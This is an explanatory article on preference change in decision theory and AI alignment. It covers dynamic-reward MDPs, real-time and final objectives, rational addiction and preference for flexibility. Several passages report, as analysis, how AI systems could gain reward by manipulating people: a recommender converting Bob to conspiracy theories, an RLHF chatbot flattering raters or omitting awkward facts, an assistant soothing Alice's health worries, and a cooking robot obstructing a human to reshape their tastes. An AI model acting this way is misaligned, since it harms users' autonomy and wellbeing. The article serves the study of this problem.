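# Preference change: choosing and optimising when what people want can change

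## What preference change is and why it complicates optimisation

Preference change is a change in what a person wants. Someone who hated olives at ten may love them at thirty, and someone who trained as a lawyer may come to want nothing to do with the law. Decision theorists, who study how people choose and how they ought to choose, have mostly set such changes aside. The standard account of rational choice starts from a fixed set of wants and works out which option serves them best. This account is harder to apply when wants can shift between a choice and its results, and harder still when the choice itself shifts them, as choosing a career or having a child may.

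Engineers now face a version of the same problem. Recommendation feeds, chatbots and other systems that learn from people usually rely on one fixed picture of each person's preferences, yet they also affect the people they learn from. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if people form their preferences partly by using a system, the system helps generate the signals it is designed to optimise. A person planning their life and an engineer designing a feed then both need to know which of a person's successive wants should count.

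### Preferences and utilities

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, and it guides what the person chooses. Many economists use the word only as shorthand for a pattern of choices. In *Preference Change* (2023), the philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli instead treat preferences as real states of mind that cause choices. They argue that people explain their actions by their preferences, and that a preference could not explain behaviour if it merely redescribed it.

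Numbers can represent a person's preferences if those preferences are orderly enough. Among other things, the person must be able to compare any two options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

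Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with a university application. The applicant gives a utility of 20 to making the effort to apply and getting in, −10 to making the effort and failing, and 0 to not applying. She thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of getting in. Applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, which is higher than the 0 for not applying, so she should apply.

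### Three changes that look alike

Suppose that a week later the same applicant no longer prefers to apply. She may have learned that competition is fiercer than she thought. If she lowers her estimate of her chance to 30 per cent, the sum becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, and staying at home is the better option, although her utilities for the three outcomes have not changed. Strohmaier and Messerli call this derived preference change. In their example, a person indifferent between two lottery tickets comes to prefer the left one on learning that it is the winner, though their desire for a winning ticket has not changed.

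Or she may be exhausted, and the application form that looks unbearable tonight will look tolerable in the morning. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a similar example about appetite, in which someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want an assistant to serve it again. They think that shifts in mood and appetite should generally not count as changes in what a person wants, though they concede that the boundary is debatable.

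The remaining possibility is that she now cares less about a degree. If the value she puts on getting in drops from 20 to 12, applying is worth 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × (−10) = −1.2, so she again stays at home. This change did not come from news about admissions, and a night's sleep will not undo it. It is a fundamental preference change, meaning a change in what someone wants that does not come from new information about how to get something they already wanted.

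Strohmaier and Messerli call a person's preference fundamental if none of the person's other preferences, together with the person's beliefs, grounds or justifies it. Fundamental preference change occurs when at least one such preference shifts, appears or disappears. They argue that people must have some fundamental preferences, because otherwise a person's reasons for preferring things would either go on forever, which a finite brain could not store, or go in a circle, which would justify nothing. This is their reply to the objection that every preference depends on something else, since even a taste for chocolate over strawberry ice cream holds only in certain circumstances.

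The definition depends on what justifies a preference, so information can still trigger a fundamental change. In one of their cases, an outgoing person receives a letter reporting the death of someone they loved, and afterwards no longer wants company. The letter changes what the person wants without giving any evidence that parties are worse than they had supposed. Some economists doubt that fundamental change ever happens. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that a model in which everyone has the same stable tastes can explain the apparent cases.

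An observer can't tell these cases apart, because they see only that the applicant did not apply. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes this difficulty with two participants whose moral choices drifted over time. An AI system might reasonably ignore the drift if the participants had stopped weighing all the information they were given. It should respect the drift if they were working out their views as they went, because the later choices would then be the considered ones. Choosing a technical remedy requires knowing which happened, and the choices alone may not show that.

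### Optimisers and Markov decision processes

An optimiser is anything that scores its options and takes the one with the highest score. The applicant doing her sums is an optimiser, and so is a feed that selects the post most likely to earn a click. For a learning system, the score comes from a reward function, a numerical measure that developers train the system to maximise. The reward function is often a model of what a person prefers.

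Most decisions of interest come in sequences, where an early step affects which later steps are possible. The usual mathematical model for these is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts, which a video app can illustrate:

- States are the situations the system may find itself in, such as the time of day and what the viewer has just watched.
- Actions are the things the system can do, here the videos it can show next.
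- Transitions give the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that nothing earlier matters, unless the state already includes a record of it.
- The reward is a number for each step, given the state, the action and the state that follows.

A policy is a rule for picking actions, and solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. In symbols, an MDP is ⟨S, A, T, R⟩, where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s. Over H steps, the best policy π maximises

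E_π [ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_H−1, a_H−1, s_H) ],

where E_π is the average over everything that might happen under π.

Economists use the same framework to describe people. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of how economists and computer scientists infer wants from behaviour, defines r(s, a) as the decision maker's "reward or utility function" and adds a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later payoffs count for less. In both versions, the same reward function R applies at every step, which assumes that the person whose preferences it represents always values a given action in a given state the same way.

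### Letting the reward function change

Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP) keeps the states and actions and adds a set Θ of conditions that the person's mind can be in. Each condition θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the probability that the world moves to state sₜ₊₁ and the person to condition θₜ₊₁, given the current state, the current condition and the system's action. Because the action is one of the inputs, the system can change the person's reward function.

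The reward functions in the model are those that the best available learning method would recover from the person at a given time. If such a method were applied to the same person twice, 80 years apart, it would almost certainly return two different functions. These functions would also reflect more than preferences. From behaviour alone, a learning method may infer that people like clickbait, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues therefore let θ stand for a "cognitive state", which can include beliefs and emotions, so a change of reward function in their model need not be a fundamental preference change. This definition is loose, but it matches the position of a designer who can observe only behaviour. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the model as a formalism for preference change and AI influence, then moves from the single user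 to whole populations.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' simplest example concerns a man called Bob. At each step, a system can either expose him to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one if he already is. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original outlook. Only Bob's outlook changes, while the outside world stays the same.

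Original Bob does not want the system to show him this material, and he does not want it to do so even if he were to become a believer. Converted Bob wants the material always, including at times when he might have lapsed. Each of the two therefore has a view about every step, whichever of them is living through it:

| What the system does in a step | Score by original Bob | Score by converted Bob |
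|---|---|---|
| Shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Does nothing | +10 | −100 |

Over three steps, a system that never shows the material earns 30 by original Bob's scores and −300 by converted Bob's. A system that always shows it earns −300 by original Bob's scores and 300 by converted Bob's. No policy is best by both sets of scores. If a policy shows the material k times on average over H steps, original Bob's total is 10(H − k) − 100k, or 10H − 110k, which is highest when k is 0 and lowest when k is H. Converted Bob's total is 100k − 100(H − k), or 200k − 100H, which is highest when k is H and lowest when k is 0.

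Carroll and colleagues call this situation normative ambiguity. A dynamic-reward model is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal according to every reward function that the person could come to have under some policy. An ordinary MDP has only one reward function, so it is never ambiguous. A model with several is unambiguous if at least one policy is optimal under all of them, and in that case preference change causes no problem for optimisation.

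The numbers are invented, and the ambiguity partly depends on them, because it would vanish if converted Bob also preferred to be left alone. But it doesn't depend on treating a point of original Bob's score as equal to a point of converted Bob's, since doubling every score in one column changes neither man's favourite policy. A more serious objection is that Bob has mainly acquired false beliefs, which would make his case a poor example of fundamental change. Carroll and colleagues find it strange to treat a shift that comes only from beliefs as a new reward function, and they suggest that a designer could score each step as the person would under correct beliefs. That would resolve Bob's case if his conversion were only a matter of false beliefs, but it would not help with someone whose tastes had changed while their beliefs stayed accurate.

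Most readers will side with original Bob, but their reasons are not in the table. A second example with the same mathematical structure shows this. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana does not want nudges. Once she has exercised, she is glad of them and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she will be tired and will object. The scores are the same as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. Here many people would side with the changed self, though others would call the nudging paternalistic. If it is right to protect original Bob and to nudge Diana, no general rule based only on the states, transitions and scores can give both answers, because these are the same in both cases.

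### Why a fuller description of the person does not help

The problem becomes an ordinary MDP again if Bob's state of mind θ is counted as part of the state of the world, so that a single reward function covers all pairs (s, θ). But someone still has to choose the reward for the step on which the system converts Bob, because he scores that step at −100 before the conversion and +100 after it.

The natural choice is to score each step by the preferences Bob has when it begins. Then converting him straight away and keeping him converted earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, while leaving him alone earns 30, so the optimiser converts him. One defence of this choice is that the present self is the one living through each moment. But it is a substantive position about whose judgement matters, and it can reward a system for changing people, depending on how many steps ahead the system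 counts. Carroll and colleagues argue that enlarging the state either implicitly assumes this position or leaves open the question of whose judgement matters.

They also prove, more generally, that an ordinary MDP can reproduce any rule for scoring a whole history of what happened and what the person was like at each point. The state contains the full history so far, and the reward is zero at every step but the last, when it equals the rule's score for the whole history. This works for a rule that always uses original Bob's scores and for one that always uses the convert's. Because the formalism can implement any decision about whose scores count, it doesn't determine which decision to make.

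Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed six answers:

- Forecast the tastes that the person will have when the results arrive, and choose so as to satisfy those.
- Since such forecasts are uncertain, keep options open, so that the later self has a wide menu to choose from.
- Let the preferences that the person has at the time of choosing govern, even over years in which the person will want something else.
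- Weigh the past, present and future selves together, much as a group reaches a decision among members who disagree.
- Have a system follow the preferences that the person would have developed if the system had not acted.
- Follow the preferences that the person endorses on reflection, including any preferences about which preferences to have and how others may change them.

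## The view that future tastes should be forecast and satisfied

The results of a choice often arrive years later, when the person living with them may have different tastes. One response is to treat those tastes as one more thing to predict. The organisation theorist James March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, describes rational choice as two guesses, one about consequences and the other about future preferences. By then, twenty years of behavioural research had changed how theorists handled the first guess, but researchers had only recently begun to examine the second. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On the Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, had already noted that later preferences may be incompatible with the initial ones, and called this an often overlooked difficulty of long-range planning.

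Suppose a woman is buying a home that she will move into in five years. Today she would score life in a city flat at 10 and life in a country house at 4. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that by then she will score the flat at 3 and the house at 9. Going by her present tastes, she should buy the flat. If she also makes March's second guess, the flat is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 and the house 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5, so she should buy the house.

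The case for the second sum is that she will have to live there. If her tastes change as she expects, the flat would suit the tastes she has when she buys it but not the ones she has by the time she moves in. People already reason this way about appetite when they buy food for dinner just after a large breakfast. According to the forecasting view, they should treat a change of taste over ten years the same way as one over ten hours.

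The sum assumes that a point means the same under both sets of tastes. Her future 9 for the house counts for almost as much as her present 10 for the flat, and nothing in the example justifies comparing them this way. The comparison would be justified if people kept the same deeper preferences throughout life, as two Chicago economists proposed.

### Fixed tastes and growing skill

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that economists can usefully treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people. Their title is the old advice not to quarrel over tastes. Their new reason for it is that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

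Their method is to look behind what people buy. In their model a household works like a small factory. It combines goods, time and skill to produce the things it ultimately wants, which they call commodities. One of these is the appreciation of music, M, which depends on the hours spent listening, t, and on a stock of musical skill, S:

M = M(t, S).

Past listening and education both add to S, which is a form of "consumption capital". The larger S is, the more appreciation an hour of listening produces. If an hour gives a novice one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener two, the experienced listener needs half as much time for each unit. She consumes more appreciation because each unit takes her less time, while the value she places on it has not changed.

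This account implies more than the statement that "she came to like music". Some of the hours a young listener spends on music are an investment, because they make later listening more rewarding. The incentive to invest weakens as fewer years remain, so the attachment to music may be stronger in youth than in old age. Appreciation can also keep rising while listening time falls.

Heroin works the other way, since using it depletes the stock. Suppose a dose yields 10 units of euphoria at first and 5 after long use, so each unit now costs twice as much. A user who cuts back only to 8 units needs 1.6 doses instead of one, which means more heroin for less euphoria. A user who cuts back to 3 units needs only 0.6 of a dose. Stigler and Becker conclude that an addict's insensitivity to price causes the growing use, whereas the usual explanation is that addiction causes the insensitivity.

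Stigler and Becker admit that no one can prove their thesis directly, and ask economists to judge it by how much it explains. A critic in Mises Daily objects that they have defined changes in taste out of existence by relabelling each one as a change in consumption capital. The objection is fair if the question is whether tastes ever change, but the relabelling is useful for forecasting satisfaction. It keeps one utility function for life, so satisfaction at thirty and at sixty are amounts of the same thing. Stigler and Becker add that applying the assumption of stable preferences consistently rules out discounting later satisfaction merely because it is later.

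The theory fits music well because the novice and the expert both want to enjoy what they hear. It is harder to apply to a lawyer who comes to want nothing to do with the law. An economist could suppose that she always wanted "meaningful work" and can no longer get it from legal practice. But an economist could suppose a deeper want like this behind any change in preferences, and without separate evidence for it, the common scale is only an assumption.

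### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned the heroin case into a general model. A person's utility at time t is

u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)],

where c is consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is a stock built up by past consumption of c. In the basic version the stock changes at the rate c − δS. New consumption adds to it, and a fraction δ of it wears off in each unit of time. The person knows all this and chooses a lifetime path of consumption that gives the highest total utility they can afford.

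A good is harmful in this model if a larger stock lowers the person's later utility or earnings. It is addictive for that person if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. This can happen only if past consumption makes a further unit more valuable. Becker and Murphy apply the definition to work, television, religion and jogging as well as drugs, and allow that a good may be addictive for one person but not another.

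A two-period example shows what foresight adds. To keep it simple, let the stock in the second period be whatever the person smoked each day in the first. These numbers are invented:

- In either period, smoking c cigarettes a day gives 10c − c² points of pleasure, so each further cigarette is worth less than the one before. Each costs 2 points in money.
- In the second period, each cigarette of the earlier daily habit adds 1 point to the pleasure of every cigarette smoked now. It also takes away 9 points through poorer health, whatever the person smokes now.

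If the person smoked c₁ a day in the first period and the second-period price is p₂, the best amount in the second period is c₂ = (10 + c₁ − p₂)/2. At a price of 2, that is 4 cigarettes plus half the earlier habit. Three people who all follow this rule in the second period, but approach the first differently, fare as follows:

| First-period approach | Cigarettes a day, first period | Cigarettes a day, second period | Points, first period | Points, second period | Total |
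|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead | 2 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Ignores the second period | 4 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Does not smoke | 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The forward-looking smoker stops at 2 cigarettes because, at that level, the immediate gain from smoking slightly more equals the later loss. The gain per extra cigarette is 4 points, which is 6 points of pleasure minus the price of 2. The later loss is also 4 points, which is 9 points of damage minus 5 points of extra pleasure spread over the 5 cigarettes smoked then. Becker and Murphy call the market price plus this later loss the full price of the good. Most of the rise from 2 to 5 happens because the example ends at that point, leaving no later health to protect. The habit accounts for only one cigarette of the rise. Becker and Murphy make a similar point about real lives, that other things being equal, older people have less future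 to lose and are more likely to become addicted.

If everyone learns in the first period that the price will rise to 5 in the second, the forward-looking smoker cuts down at once, from 2 cigarettes to 1, and smokes 3 in the second period. The smoker who ignores the future still smokes 4 in the first period and cuts down only when the price goes up. Becker and Murphy treat this difference as a main way to tell rational addicts from short-sighted ones.

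Some critics complained that the theory portrays addicts as happy, when many are miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often take up a drug because of a divorce, a death or some other unhappy event, and would be unhappier still without it. A temporary shock can also have permanent effects. A soldier under extreme stress may build up a large enough stock of past consumption to keep using after he comes home, although without the stress he would eventually have abstained. This explains how a rational person can be both addicted and unhappy, but not why an addict might wish that someone would stop them, because on this theory a person who foresaw the consequences correctly can only lose by being stopped.

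### The evidence from cigarette prices

The main test is whether future prices affect present smoking. *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1990) estimated that a 10 per cent price rise lasting one period cuts consumption by 3 per cent in that period, 1.5 per cent in the next and about 0.7 per cent in the period before. The last figure matters most here, because a smoker who never looked ahead would have no reason to react to a price that had not yet changed. The data were yearly cigarette sales per head in each American state from 1955 to 1985. In the version published in 1994, the response to price was almost twice as large in the long run as in the short run, as one would expect if habits take time to adjust.

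*Is Addiction "Rational"?* reports that these earlier results are very fragile, but supplies better evidence for the same prediction. It uses monthly data to test how smokers responded to state cigarette tax increases that were enacted but not yet in effect, so smokers could have known about them in advance. Consumption fell after the announcements.

So at least some smokers look ahead. But a smoker can anticipate a tax without knowing how another year of smoking will change what they want, and the forecasting view requires them to know that too. Becker and Murphy also cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per head fell by 34 per cent in the 11 years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964. Smokers who cut down were responding to news about their health, so the fall is little evidence that they could predict their own tastes.

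The fall in smoking before a tax rise does not show that smokers carry out a single consistent plan, either. Someone who expects to give in to cravings next year, and wishes they would not, also has a reason to smoke less today. Becker and Murphy contrast their theory with accounts in which different personalities compete for control of a person, and the one that wants to quit joins Alcoholics Anonymous to weaken the other. Both kinds of theory are compatible with the fall in smoking, but only Becker and Murphy's has the person trying to maximise the lifetime total all along.

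### Two objectives for a system

A system that serves a person can aim at future satisfaction in two ways, and Carroll and colleagues give each a formula. The real-time objective scores each moment by the preferences that the person has at that moment. With θₜ for the person's condition at step t, the total over H steps is

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_θ_H−1(s_H−1, a_H−1, s_H).

The final objective scores every moment, including the first, by the preferences the person ends up with, so R_θ_H replaces the reward function in every term. If a child hates piano practice but grows into an adult who is grateful for it, the real-time objective scores the early lessons by the child's preferences, while the final objective scores them by the adult's.

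The real-time objective uses what people want at each moment, while the final objective relies on their tendency to refine their judgements over time. Becker and Murphy's lifetime total is a real-time total in which the stock of past consumption takes the place of θ.

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning come close to the real-time objective. They learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and the reward at each step is usually a measure of engagement, such as clicks. Each click depends on the user's frame of mind at that moment, which the feed may have helped to produce, and the system learns to maximise total clicks.

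Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare finished responses, and the developers train the chatbot to produce the kinds of responses that people rated highly. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the final objective because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts. The match is loose, and Carroll and colleagues also liken RLHF to an objective that counts only a single step.

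Both objectives can favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The real-time objective did so in the three-step case. Over H steps, it gives −100 + 100(H − 1) for converting him, because original Bob scores only the first exposure, and 10H for leaving him alone. The final objective gives 100H for converting him, because converted Bob scores every step, including the one that converted him.

| Steps | Convert Bob, real-time score | Convert Bob, final score | Leave Bob alone, either score |
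|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 1,000 | 100 |

A system with the real-time objective converts Bob if it counts three or more steps. If inaction scores 0 instead of 10, the options tie at two steps, and the system still converts him at three or more. A system with the final objective converts him even if it counts only one step, because the sum no longer includes the original Bob's opinion.

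### Making people easy to please

Critics object that both objectives reward a system for making people easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly and is truly satisfied, and the forecast of her tastes is accurate because the assistant caused them.

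The incentive exists even when the new preference isn't bad for the person. In another of their examples, a robot and a human cook together in a video game. At first the human likes delivering finished soups and doesn't care for carrying onions, but they come to enjoy whichever job they do. Each soup takes three onions and one delivery, so someone who likes carrying onions enjoys themselves more often. A robot with the real-time objective can therefore raise its score by blocking the plates until the human gives up and carries onions. The robot deceives no one and the new taste is harmless, but the robot has still obstructed the human for a higher score.

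Whether converting Bob is worthwhile also depends on the sizes of the scores. This is hard to defend, because the scores measure how intensely each version of Bob reacts, and the two versions may not share a scale. If converted Bob's scores were twice as large, converting him would be worthwhile from the second step, but if they were a tenth as large, it would never be.

Carroll and colleagues note that the real-time objective can even reject a policy that every version of the person agrees is best. Suppose a viewer always prefers documentaries to quiz shows. When calm, she scores them 2 and 1, and when excited, 20 and 10. A quiz show leaves her excited for the next programme, and a documentary leaves her calm. If she starts calm, two documentaries earn 2 + 2 = 4, while a quiz show followed by a documentary earns 1 + 20 = 21. The system shows her the quiz show first because that total is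 higher, although she prefers documentaries in either mood.

These objections also apply to a person choosing alone. If Bob could foresee his conversion and was guided only by how satisfied he would later feel, he ought to seek out the conspiracy theories himself. Most people in his position would refuse, which suggests that they care about more than their own future contentment.

A defender can answer that a rule against changing people would prohibit much that they value. Teachers and therapists change what people want, and so does Diana's AI trainer, whose nudges she resents when tired and welcomes after exercise. The defender needs a way to approve of Diana's change without approving of Bob's, and Stigler and Becker's theory suggests scoring both the earlier and later selves by something they both want. Tired Diana presumably wants to be healthy too, and exercise makes her better at achieving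 that, much as practice makes a listener better at enjoying music. Bob wants to understand the world both before and after his conversion, and the conspiracy theories make him worse at it.

This is the best reply for the forecasting view, because it keeps the concern for how life will go later and removes the reward for merely lowering someone's standards. But clicks and ratings only record how people react, not which deeper want, if any, a reaction serves, so a designer would have to identify those wants and measure progress towards them separately. Where a change is fundamental, the earlier and later selves may share no want that settles their disagreement, and the designer would again have to add up their conflicting scores.

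## The view that options should be kept open

The woman choosing between a city flat and a country house could put the decision off. Suppose a developer offers her, for a fee, the right to pick either one on moving day. By then she will know what she wants, so she could seemingly choose well without predicting her preferences. But she may still need to predict them to decide whether the fee is worth paying.

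The economist Tjalling Koopmans made an early attempt to express the idea mathematically in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (Koopmans 1962), which he published in its final form in 1964. The paper is about long-range economic planning, in which planners usually rank whole programmes of future consumption as if they already knew every later preference. In a short summary printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he described his aim as expressing "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences". The later choice might be between different goods at the same date, between the same goods spread differently over time, or both.

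### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) worked out what such a preference implies for a person who chooses in two stages. She first picks a menu, meaning a set of options, and later picks one option from it. For example, a diner who books a restaurant months ahead fixes which dishes will be available but not what she will order.

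If the diner knew exactly what she would want that evening, a menu would be worth as much to her as its best dish. A restaurant serving both steak and chicken would be no better than one serving only her favourite of the two. So if she strictly prefers the restaurant with both dishes to a steakhouse and to a chicken restaurant, she is behaving like someone unsure of her future tastes.

Kreps assumed that the diner can rank all the possible menus in a consistent order and added two axioms:

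- A menu is never worse than a smaller menu that it contains.
- If adding some dishes to a menu is worthless, adding them to a bigger menu that contains the first is worthless too.

The second axiom assumes that adding chicken to a steak-only menu gains a diner nothing if she would be at least as happy with steak whatever her mood. Adding chicken still gains her nothing if the menu also has fish, because she can still order steak. A diner would violate the axiom if she valued chicken only when fish was also available, because she thought three dishes gave her a real choice and two did not.

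According to Kreps's theorem, anyone whose rankings satisfy these conditions chooses as if she had a list S of possible later tastes and valued each menu x by the sum

V(x) = Σ_s max_b U(b, s),

where the maximum is over the dishes b in the menu and U(b, s) is the value of dish b under taste s. For each taste, she finds the best dish on the menu, and she then adds up the values of those dishes. The converse also holds, so anyone who values menus in this way satisfies both axioms.

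Suppose that steak alone is worth 0.9 to the diner, chicken alone 0.1, and a menu with both 1. Two possible tastes produce these values:

| Possible later taste | Value of steak | Value of chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Wants steak | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wants chicken | 0 | 0.1 |

The steakhouse scores 0.9 from the first taste and 0 from the second. The restaurant that serves both dishes scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, because the diner can order whichever she turns out to want.

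### What the choices reveal about tastes

The 0.9 is the probability that she will want steak multiplied by the utility of getting it when she does. If getting the dish she wants is worth 1 point in either mood, she has a 90 per cent chance of wanting steak. But she might instead think the two moods equally likely and care far more about her dinner when she wants steak. If steak is then worth 1.8 points and chicken, when she wants it, only 0.2, the products are again 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Only the product of probability and utility affects her choice of menu, so an observer cannot separate the two. The observer can infer even less from her ranking alone, because values of 0.6, 0.4 and 1 would put the three menus in the same order.

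The list of tastes is also uncertain. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of a person who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. With dishes filled in, two quite different lists of tastes both fit her choices:

| Dish | Taste A1 | Taste A2 | Taste A3 | Taste B1 | Taste B2 | Taste B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
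| Steak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Fish | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

With list A, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. With list B they are worth 3, 5 and 6, which gives the same ranking. Yet the lists have no taste in common, because each taste in list A has one favourite and a tie between the other two dishes, while no taste in list B has any ties.

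Dekel and colleagues address this by adding gambles to the menu. Suppose the diner can have steak, or can let a coin decide between chicken and fish. The restaurant then offers a second coin toss, between steak and chicken. If her possible tastes are those in list A, the new gamble adds nothing, because under every taste something already on the menu is at least as good. Under taste B2, the new gamble is the best option, because it is worth 1.5 on average and the others are worth 1 each. Adding it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5 under list B but leaves it at 5 under list A, so whether she is willing to pay for it shows which list describes her possible tastes.

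They prove that the list of tastes is essentially unique if each later taste values a gamble by its average utility. Such a list exists under mild conditions. The main one is that the diner is no better or worse off if she may also toss a coin to choose between the items on her menu. A person who is more uncertain, in their sense, must have a longer list, so the length of the list measures her uncertainty. In 2007, Dekel and colleagues published a correction with stronger axioms for two of their three versions of the theorem. The probabilities still have no separate meaning, because the rescaling of 0.9 and 0.1 also works when menus contain gambles.

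Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, separates them by letting the menu depend on a public event. In his example, a retailer agrees a contract today and learns tomorrow how much stock she wants, while everyone can see whether consumer confidence is high or low. For the diner, the public event could be the weather. Suppose hot and cold days are equally likely, and each day's menu has two gambles between steak and chicken, one leaning towards steak and the other towards chicken. She is indifferent between adding 5 percentage points to the steak-leaning gamble's chance of steak on cold days and adding 10 points on hot days. Either improvement matters only if she wants steak, so she must think she is twice as likely to want it on cold days.

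Suppose also that an extra 15 points of chicken on cold days is worth as much to her as an extra 5 on hot days. Then she must be a third as likely to want chicken on cold days as on hot ones. The only beliefs that satisfy both conditions are an 80 per cent chance of wanting steak on cold days and a 40 per cent chance on hot days. With more possible tastes, the observer needs more events that shift her beliefs in different ways.

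The calculation assumes that the weather affects how likely she is to want steak but not how much she enjoys it when she does. Sadowski proves that this assumption places no restriction on her choice of contracts, so no such choice could show it to be false. The beliefs are unique only if the observer already accepts the assumption.

Watching what she orders is more direct. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine a person's ranking of menus with how often she later picks each option. If she orders steak nine nights in ten, her orders fit a 90 per cent chance of wanting steak better than a 50 per cent chance. Her orders can also reveal mistakes. Someone who pays extra for a menu with salad but always orders steak may have anticipated a taste that never arrives. Someone who would have paid nothing to add salad to the menu, but often orders it for reasons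 other than breaking a tie, has overlooked a taste. Ahn and Sarver show that when neither mistake occurs, the combined choices determine both the probabilities and the utilities. Menu choices alone can't show how often people make these forecasting mistakes.

### Whether the diner has to predict her tastes

Kreps's axioms don't require the diner to think about her future self. She could satisfy both by always booking the place with more dishes, and the theorem would still yield a list of tastes for her. Kraus and Sagi (2002) make this complaint in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, noting that the theorem doesn't tie her ranking of menus to anything she later chooses. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether a person foresees the tastes in their model or the list is only a way of describing what she does.

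When she gives up nothing by keeping an option open, she hardly needs a forecast either, because the longer menu is at least as good whatever her tastes turn out to be.

The need for a forecast comes with the cost. With a 70 per cent chance that her tastes would change, the home buyer's best purchase was the house, at 7.5 points. The right to choose later gives her the flat at 10 if her tastes stay the same and the house at 9 if they change. It is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 9 = 9.3, so she should pay up to 1.8 points for it. The figure depends on how likely she thinks the change is:

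| Chance that her tastes change | Best single home | Right to choose later | Most she should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 6.5 | 9.5 | 3 |
| 70 per cent | 7.5 | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| 95 per cent | 8.75 | 9.05 | 0.3 |

A rough forecast is often enough. If the fee is 1 point, she should pay it whenever the chance of a change is between about 17 and 83 per cent. If she must buy now, she needs a finer judgement under the forecasting view, because her best choice changes from the flat to the house as the chance passes 50 per cent. She also does not have to separate probability from intensity, as an observer might wish to. She only needs to know how much each possible taste should count in the decision, which already combines the two.

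She could avoid probabilities by judging each choice by its worst case, a rule that Dekel and colleagues' most general model allows. The flat could turn out to be worth only 3 and the house only 4, while the right to choose later is worth at least 9, so she would give up as many as 5 points for it. But she still has to list the tastes she might acquire and score the homes by each one. Under this rule, she would also give up the same amount when she is 95 per cent sure which home she will want and the expected gain from keeping the choice open is only 0.3.

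Kraus and Sagi allow for a person who cannot yet say which of two future options is better. She keeps both open, and consistency requires only that she not later pick something she was willing to rule out. They show that such a person can value flexibility without attaching probabilities to her future tastes. Their theory still includes a set of possible utility functions, and she needs some way of combining them to decide how much to give up for flexibility.

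So a person can prefer flexibility without predicting their tastes, but to decide how much to give up for it, they must judge which tastes are possible and how much each should count. This is less demanding than March's second guess, because they can remain unsure which taste they will have.

Kreps's theorem does not cover choices that change what the chooser wants. In his formula, the list of tastes and their values is the same whichever menu the diner picks. If the home buyer rents in the city while she waits, and living there makes her want the flat, the delay has affected the preference it was meant to serve. Original Bob's case is even harder, because the first axiom implies that adding conspiracy theories to what he can watch tomorrow never makes his position worse. Yet he would rather not have them available if he thought he might watch them and be converted.

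### Valuing opportunity whatever one comes to want

The economist Robert Sugden defends giving people a wide range of options without relying on any list of tastes. He doubts that people always have a stable preference to predict. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, reports that a person who faces the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes has roughly a 25 per cent chance of choosing differently the second time.

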